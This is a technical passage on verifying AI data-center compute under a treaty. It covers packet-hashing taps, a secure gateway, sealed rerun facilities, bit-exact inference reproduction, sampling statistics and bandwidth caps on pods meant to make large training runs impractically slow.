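Suppose a user asks the example data center's chat service for a recipe. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* traces such a request through the whole system. As the answer leaves the building, a tap hashes it in groups of packets, without detecting where one answer ends and the next begins. The tap sends the hashes to both sides without timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Each side records when the hashes arrive. The prover stores the original packets and keeps a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which prompt, answer or file.

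Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to enter the matching packets into a sealed facility inside its building, along with the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the work. Computers there hash the packets again, reassemble the prompt and the answer, and run the declared model on the prompt. If the result matches the recorded answer, they check the work against the treaty's rules, for example by looking up the model on an approved list. The verifier learns only whether the record passed.

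If the packets are missing or don't match their hash, the prover fails the check outright. If the packets match but the rerun produces a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. If the facility's computers produce different results from each other, no result leaves the facility and the two sides also have to investigate.

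The facility would contain at least three small clusters, one each for the prover, the verifier and a third party, with hardware and software from different suppliers. All three would receive the same data. They could use ordinary AI chips for the heavy computation, because a small, simple device would give the chips only the inputs and withhold the prover's claimed output, so a tampered chip couldn't copy it.

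Hashing packets in larger groups produces less data to store but means the facility has to rerun more work to check each hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing every packet separately would produce about 200 petabytes of hashes a year for 100,000 GPUs. With one hash per month, the facility would have to rerun a month of work to check it. In their example, each hash covers 150 packets of one token each. If the service sends a 120-token answer and then a 70-token answer, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the facility has to rerun both.

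Small groups also make the content easier to guess. If a packet holds one token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier can hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look for a match. A specialized chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ combinations in a month. If each token has about 1,000 likely successors, that is enough to guess a sequence of almost seven tokens. This is why the recommendation is to put at least ten tokens in each wrapper. Hashing 100 packets together would also solve the problem.

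### The Secure Gateway Device

Each side has reason to distrust a tap that the other side built. A dishonest prover could build one that reports false hashes, and a dishonest verifier could build one that leaks the prover's data. Inspecting the chips would not resolve this distrust. Cankaya notes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that researchers in nuclear arms control have tried without success for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust.

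The Secure Gateway Device of Cankaya and colleagues avoids the need for a shared trusted chip. It sits on the data center's outside links and processes traffic in stages:

1. A scrubber overwrites parts of the packet headers that could carry hidden messages, then releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
2. The verifier's processor hashes the content of the packets.
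3. The prover's processor receives the hashes and sends them on to the verifier with new timing, in case the verifier's processor has hidden something in the signal.

Optical splitters between the stages let each side check the other. The prover receives a copy of the outgoing hashes and recomputes them from its own data to confirm that nothing else is leaving. The verifier receives a copy of what the prover's processor forwards and confirms that the hashes are unchanged. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these are only glass, so inspectors can examine them under a microscope.

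Some header fields need random values for security, but a side that chose those values alone could hide a message in them. The two sides therefore choose them together. Each picks a number and shows the other its hash. After exchanging hashes, they reveal the numbers and combine them. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's, so neither controls the result.

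### Hashing tests at 400 gigabits per second

In 2026 the hardware firm Amodo Design tested whether existing equipment can hash all the traffic on a full 400-gigabit link. Such a link can carry about 33 million packets per second if each is 1,500 bytes long, but 595 million at the minimum size of 64 bytes. Each packet takes some work regardless of its length, so traffic made up of small packets is much harder to handle.

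Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* compares three main methods, SipHash, AES-GMAC and BLAKE3, on a 32-core, 64-thread server processor. When the data was already in memory, SipHash exceeded 400 gigabits per second at every packet size. The table shows the results for packets arriving over a real link.

| Packet size | Which methods kept up with the arriving traffic? |
|---|---|
| 64 and 128 bytes | None, even though the test equipment could not fill the link with 64-byte packets |
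| 512 bytes | None, though 64 cores might be enough |
| 1,500 bytes | SipHash with 48 threads, AES-GMAC with 63 |
| 4,096 bytes | AES-GMAC with 16 threads, SipHash with 32 |
| 9,000 bytes | All three |

Amodo Design also tried NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a programmable network card that would take up much less space than a server. The card's encryption hardware reached a limit of about 162 gigabits per second for every packet size, because each packet had to cross the card's memory twice. The card's 16 general-purpose cores were also too slow for the full link.

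Dedicating a server to each link would be impractical inside a data center with tens of thousands of links, but it could work at the edge. The example data center sends about 7.5 gigabytes per second to its users. At 250 bytes per packet, that is 30 million packets per second, slightly fewer than the server handled in the 1,500-byte test.

The fastest methods, SipHash and AES-GMAC, may not suit the gateway. Both use a secret key, which the prover would need to recompute the hashes and check for leaks. But neither is designed to stop someone who knows the key from finding different data with the same hash. BLAKE3 does not have this problem, but it kept up only with the largest packets. Another option is SHA-3, a standard hash without a key. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 12 SHA-3 circuits could hash about 410 gigabits per second on 13% of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. Amodo Design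 plans to test FPGAs but has not yet done so.

### How many records to check

The formula given earlier for random checks shows how many the verifier needs. If a fraction f of the prover's records is false or undeclared, n checks find at least one of them with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1% and n is 300, P is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | If 0.1% are false |
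|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |

As a rule of thumb, reaching 95% confidence takes about 3/f checks. If 1% of the records represented 1% of the computing, that share would equal 200 of the example's 20,000 chips working full time. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

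Most importantly, the formula assumes that undeclared work leaves a record. The verifier cannot select a job whose traffic never crosses a tap, so the checks need a complete inventory of links. The prover must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will choose.

The formula also assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false. If this works only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding a 1% violation, instead of 95%. Also, f is a share of records, not of computing, so a prover could hide a lot of undeclared work in a few records if some represent far more computing than others. The verifier could compensate by selecting records with probability proportional to the chip time they claim.

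Technical faults can also cause mismatches. If they spoil 0.1% of an honest prover's records, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding at least one bad record. A single mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of cheating.

### Reruns that give different results

Even an honest rerun may not reproduce the original output. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs split long sums in different ways depending on the chip, the software and the number of requests they process together. The differences are tiny at first, but one of them can change a token, which can then change the rest of the answer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across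 GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study of 12 hardware and software setups in which reasoning models diverged on nearly every problem within about 100 tokens.

One approach is to measure the noise and look for larger differences. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, which fixes the random choices in picking tokens. The verifier feeds the whole recorded answer through the model at once, which is faster than generating it again. At each position, it compares the recorded token with the one its own copy would have picked. More than 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest. When two tokens differ, the method scores the mismatch by how much higher the verifier's copy rated its own token.

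This score distinguished a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. With compressed samples of the model's activations, two tokens were enough. The method was less sensitive when the provider and verifier used different GPUs, and for one 30-billion-parameter model the standard score then failed to detect a slight change in how randomly the model picks tokens. The tests covered compressed weights, wrong settings and simulated bugs. The method would detect a secretly fine-tuned model only if that model's outputs differed from the approved model's by more than the noise.

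The best argument for requiring exact reruns is that tolerating any noise lets the prover hide some data in its outputs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a facility with 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that exact reruns are often possible with unmodified software. Repeated runs matched in every bit when they used the same chip model, weights, software, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per pass. Some programs for compressed models were exceptions because the order of their additions depends on chance timing inside the GPU.

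The verifier may not need the same type of chip as the prover. Cankaya wrote software for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models, and it exactly reproduced the intermediate results of a four-billion-parameter model. The prover would only have to keep a hash of one result from late in the calculation, since any earlier error would probably change that result. Rerunning 3,200 typical requests to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. One AI chip could do this in about an hour, and perhaps 30 server processors could do it in a day, including the extra computation needed to imitate GPU rounding.

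Training is harder to repeat than inference because the backward pass and the all-reduce can also add numbers in an unpredictable order. But developers can choose software that keeps the order the same on every run. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact reruns of all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with a slowdown of 9% to 13%. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) can repeat the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor, for both training and inference. No published test has repeated a frontier-scale training run in this way.

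If two reruns of a training run give different results, a referee can find out which is right without repeating the whole run. *Verde* (2025) uses hashed checkpoints to find the first step where the reruns differ, then the first operation within that step that differs. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

### Traffic between the chips

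The traffic between chips is the most direct evidence of training, but its volume is far too large to store. Recording a 256-GPU unit's scale-out links at full speed for a day would fill about 79,000 28-terabyte drives, which would cost roughly €40 million, more than three times the price of the unit. Even the gradients that one copy of DeepSeek-R1 sends in a large ring would fill about 830 drives a day.

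The prover would therefore have to reproduce the traffic on request. If the optical switch described earlier samples one piece of a gradient during a ring all-reduce, that piece may be a sum from many copies of the model, so the prover might have to rerun the whole training step. In the DeepSeek example, with 31 million tokens per step and 37 billion parameters in use per token, rerunning a step would take about 6.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about two hours on one chip at the speed assumed earlier.

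The facility also needs the model's exact state before the step. If the prover saved a checkpoint of up to 9.4 terabytes every hour, the facility would have to rerun an average of 180 steps to reach a randomly chosen one. At 300 checks a month, this would occupy about 140 chips, a fifth as many as the training run would need. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, about 24 chips would be enough, but the checkpoints would take up 1.4 petabytes a day.

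Reproducing the numbers does not guarantee a matching hash, because the hash also depends on how the network software divides them into packets, which can vary between runs. Amodo Design calls the choice of exactly what to hash the most important open question. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* says unpublished research has solved the packet problem with custom network software. The paper recommends tapping the front-end network first, because prompts and answers are easier to interpret than activations or gradients.

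Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was run correctly without revealing the data, could eventually replace the sealed facility. The same working paper cites a system that needs 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Ten GPUs could produce about 1,100 proofs a day, enough to rule out violations in more than 0.28% of requests with 95% confidence. But current proofs don't reproduce the GPU's rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose tying proofs of training to traffic that physical taps record between machines.

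### Working prototypes

Several parts of the system work separately, but nobody has published a test of the whole chain.

| Part | Most advanced version |
|---|---|
| Hashing a 400-gigabit link | Works on a server for packets of 1,500 bytes or more |
| Secure Gateway Device | Simulated in software at about 39 megabits per second |
| Header scrubber | Works at 100 gigabits per second in a programmable switch, but only for a user who trusts the switch |
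| Rerunning inference | Works in software, exactly or within a tolerance |
| Rerunning training | Exact for fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion parameters |
| Sealed facility | Design only |

The simulated gateway is about 1,500 times too slow for the example data center's outside links, so its designers base their confidence on similar components that others have already built. The sealed facility has precedents in nuclear arms control, where inspectors have used devices that analyze secret measurements of a warhead and release only a yes or no. Those devices did one simple task, but the facility would have to run large AI models.

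*Fides*, a paper on an open-source software testbed for a packet-hashing tap, reports that Amodo Design listed 17 areas of work needed for taps and recomputation and rated only four as active.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest a first demonstration with one inference server, one FPGA-based gateway and one verification server. They expect it to take a small team of engineers a few months and the parts to cost less than the team's time. The test could measure how often honest records fail verification, which the two states would need to know before agreeing on how to respond to a mismatch.

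## Capping bandwidth to block large training runs

A device at the boundary of each pod could limit how fast data crosses it, leaving enough bandwidth to serve users but too little to exchange gradients. This is cruder than checking the content of traffic, which requires a sealed facility that nobody has built yet, but the verifier doesn't need to read or record any traffic. A bandwidth cap could also make a forbidden training run too slow to be worth starting, whereas a tap can only reveal it.

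### From fixed sets to bandwidth caps

The idea has roots in US export controls. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank CNAS, says the US Department of Commerce signaled interest in governance features on chips in an October 2023 request for comment. Ansari mentions a proposal, from a Commerce Department request, to limit communication between chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved pod.

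In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND introduced the "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that test their own connections and stop working if someone adds another chip to the group. This makes repairs difficult, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a replacement would be mistaken for an unauthorized addition. The paper also describes a more flexible version, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its partners and only a regulator can raise the number of chips it may connect to. It leaves open what group size and bandwidth would be right.

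Both versions need new chips. Scher and Thiergart moved the limit into the networking equipment so it would also work with chips already in use, provided inspectors can enter the building. Ansari rates such external limits as achievable in the near term and limits built into chips as speculative.

Scher and Thiergart suggested a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction for a pod of 128 H100 GPUs. They started from their estimate of 131 gigabytes of gradients per second for training Llama 3.1 405B. They assumed that better training methods could send 1/100 as much data per exchange and exchange it 1/100 as often, which leaves 13.1 megabytes per second. The suggested cap is about 100 times lower than that, so it would slow even this more efficient run about 100-fold.

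This cap was only slightly above their estimate of 85 kilobytes of text per second for inference. At the more recent speed of 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, the same pod would exchange about 2.6 megabytes per second, 20 times the cap. They offered the cap only as an illustration, but the two sides would have to recalculate any such cap as inference gets faster.

| Proposal | Group of chips | Cap |
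|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department request, as described by Ansari | Approved pod | 1 GB/s |
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100 GPUs | 125 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Server with 2 A100 GPUs | 1 MB/s |
| Lucid Computing | Rack of 72 GB200 GPUs | 125 MB/s |

The highest of these caps would not have stopped the DiLoCo example for DeepSeek-R1, which needed about 336 megabytes per second.

### Sizing a cap for a rack

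Lucid Computing's 2026 design starts from the greatest legitimate load. Each pod is a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs that serves a model with six trillion parameters, the company's estimate for Anthropic's Fable. The model uses 400 billion parameters per token, so reading one token takes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations. At half its top speed, the rack performs 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and can read

3.6 × 10¹⁷ / (8 × 10¹¹) = 450,000 tokens per second.

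At four bytes per token, this is 1.8 megabytes of incoming text per second, or 5 to 6 with a generous allowance for encryption and formatting. Images take up more space, at 50 to 150 bytes per token. A rack processing only images could therefore receive up to 68 megabytes per second, slightly more than the company's upper figure of 60.

The rack's outgoing traffic is about 100,000 tokens per second, which the company puts at 1 to 2 megabytes per second. If each token were sent in its own 200-byte wrapper, the traffic would be about 20 megabytes per second.

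The proposed cap is 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. That is about twice the largest of these loads, so an honest operator serving text should never reach it. Image generation could exceed it, because 72 GPUs might send about 135 megabytes per second by the ratio given earlier for a fast image generator. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting most pods to text and giving additional oversight to the few that handle images or video.

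### The estimated slowdown

The design also includes a router that sends each user request to one of at least 100 racks, chosen at random. Racks can't contact each other directly, so an operator can't reliably send data to a particular rack.

Lucid Computing tests the design against a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate of the current frontier. In ordinary training, a copy of this model would occupy 36 racks and send about 120 terabytes per step, or 3.3 terabytes per rack. Sending that data at the capped rate takes 7.4 hours, while the computation takes about nine seconds. Training would be about 2,900 times slower, even without the random routing.

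Low-communication methods avoid most of this exchange, but they need a full copy of the model in each group of chips. The weights, gradients and optimizer state would take up at least 480 terabytes, and a rack has 30.5 terabytes of memory, including the memory attached to its ordinary processors. Each copy would have to span at least 16 racks, with activations crossing between them for every token. The company's lower bound for the slowdown follows in four steps:

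1. Without a cap, each rack could train on 12,000 tokens per second.
2. Data for each token crosses the 15 boundaries between racks twice, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. Even if compression shrinks each transfer to 8,000 bytes, that is 240,000 bytes per token.
3. At 125 megabytes per second, the cap allows about 520 tokens per second per rack, which is 23 times slower.
4. Because of the random routing, only about one delivery in 16 reaches a rack that can use it. This leaves 33 tokens per second, about 370 times slower than without the restrictions.

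The company rounds this down and claims a slowdown of at least 350 times. If the example data center had 278 of these racks, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take almost five months without the restrictions and nearly 150 years with them.

This is Lucid Computing's estimate for its own design, and the calculations come from an AI research tool based on Claude. Nobody had built or attacked the design when the company published it, though the company was working on a version for outside testing. The document's main text puts the slowdown at 350, but the appendix supports a more cautious 100, because two unproven improvements in training could together reduce the slowdown to about 140.

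The result depends even more on who controls the routers. If the operator could choose which racks share a router, the slowdown could fall to about 25 times, so the company wants the verifier to assign racks at random and reshuffle them regularly. With a 25-fold slowdown, the run in the example would still take ten years.

The slowdown is also inversely proportional to the cap, so raising the cap to 10 gigabits per second would reduce the slowdown from 370 times to 37 times. Smaller models are slowed less too. Repeating the four steps for a model only twice the current frontier size, with the same proportions and 8,000-byte transfers, gives a slowdown of about 70 times.

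### Costs to the operator

Under the cap, loading the six-trillion-parameter model onto a rack would take more than 13 hours at one byte per parameter. The design allows each rack only 4 terabytes of fast local storage, too little for a spare copy, so a rack that restarted might have to download the model again.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that lets a pod use a fast connection occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the same model would load in two minutes, and cameras could confirm that the operator had switched back to the slow connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the model is allowed before passing it on. This gives up some secrecy but helps keep unapproved models out of the pods.

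Lucid Computing thinks its hardest requirement is that pods do nothing but inference. To search the web or run code, a model has to write a request to a program outside the pod, which does the work and returns the result as a new prompt.

The new prompt goes to a random rack, which probably has no KV cache for the conversation and has to read all of it again. If an agent's text grows evenly to 100,000 tokens over 50 tool calls, the chips would read about 100,000 tokens in total with a saved cache and about 2.6 million without one. Fetching the cache from elsewhere would not help. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, the cap would let through the cache for only about 1,800 tokens per second, and the rack can reread text 250 times as fast.

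Ordinary chat services would also lose efficiency. Without any caching, DeepSeek's chips would have read 2.3 times as many tokens on the day covered by its statistics. The company's cap leaves room for the repeated text, but the company says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

Developers could not train, fine-tune or interactively debug models inside these pods, or install software as needed. Training that the treaty still allows would need separate clusters with a different kind of monitoring.

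Bandwidth caps would also slow scientific programs. If ten racks shared the 1.1-terabyte Fourier transform described earlier, each exchange would take about 13 minutes. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which caps would block frontier training but permit legitimate scientific computing, and Lucid Computing's calculation covers only inference.

### What a cap leaves possible

A cap has no effect on work that stays inside one pod. At eight bytes per parameter, the 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory in a GB200 rack could hold the training state of a model with about 1.7 trillion parameters, not counting activations. At the speed assumed in the design, the rack would need 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and 11 years to perform 10²⁶. The cap would therefore suit a treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ operations better than one with a limit of 10²⁵.

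Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can improve an existing model with much less computing. Lucid Computing excludes both from its estimate when they fit in one pod, and leaves them for a later phase based on recomputation. Synthetic data would also pass through the cap easily, because it leaves the pod as ordinary text. Scher and Thiergart warn that caps might do little to slow training if generating such data came to take up most of the computing.

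The company expects its restrictions to stop runs with smaller models from spreading efficiently over several pods. That seems optimistic, since the DiLoCo example needed less than three times the bandwidth that the cap allows. Simple byte counters would still be useful, because such a run would keep each rack's connection busy in both directions for weeks, while a rack serving text would receive at most about 6 megabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart also suggest separate caps for incoming and outgoing traffic. A rack that serves only text could operate with an incoming cap of 10 megabytes per second, about a thirtieth of what the DiLoCo example needed.

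Opinions differ on how long caps would remain effective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts modest near-term benefits that probably won't last as distributed training improves. Scher and Thiergart think that better training methods are unlikely to close the bandwidth gap between gradients and text completely, but that the caps may have to change.

### Caps, passive monitoring and content checks

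| | Bandwidth caps | Passive monitoring | Content checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of deployment | Under two years, according to Scher and Thiergart | Soon at the building's edge; years for the links between pods | Slowest, because the sealed facility is still only a design |
| What the verifier learns | Traffic volume | Volume, timing and perhaps addresses | Whether sampled records pass, if the sealed facility works |
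| Disruption | High: new network layout, no training in capped pods | Low with passive taps | Moderate: large archives and repeatable software |
| Assurance | Makes large runs very slow, but says nothing about small ones | Can show that traffic resembles training | Strongest: can confirm that declared work produced the traffic |

The main advantage of a cap over passive monitoring is that it works before anyone interprets the evidence. A verifier who relies on alerts has to investigate false alarms while a real run may be continuing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point out that a hard cap still works when monitoring is too slow to record short bursts. But mistakes in setting a cap do more harm to the operator, because a cap that is too low slows the service for every user, while an alert threshold that is too low leads to an unnecessary inspection.

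Caps also protect secrets well, because the limiter only has to count bytes and the traffic can stay encrypted. Each side could build its own limiter, and the operator could connect the two in series, as Lucid Computing suggests. As with taps, the inventory of links has to be complete, since a single uncapped cable could carry more data than all the capped ones.

Securing a bandwidth cap is harder than building one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits bandwidth with programmable network cards. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work cautions that indirect methods like this one are hard to secure against a determined adversary.

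Caps in networking equipment are also easy to reverse. Scher and Thiergart see this as useful if large training runs become safe enough to permit, but a state leaving the treaty could also quickly restore its full bandwidth.

Under a treaty that bans all large new training runs, bandwidth caps could cover most of a data center's chips. If the treaty lets some developers keep training, their clusters need full bandwidth, so the verifier would have to rely on taps and content checks there.
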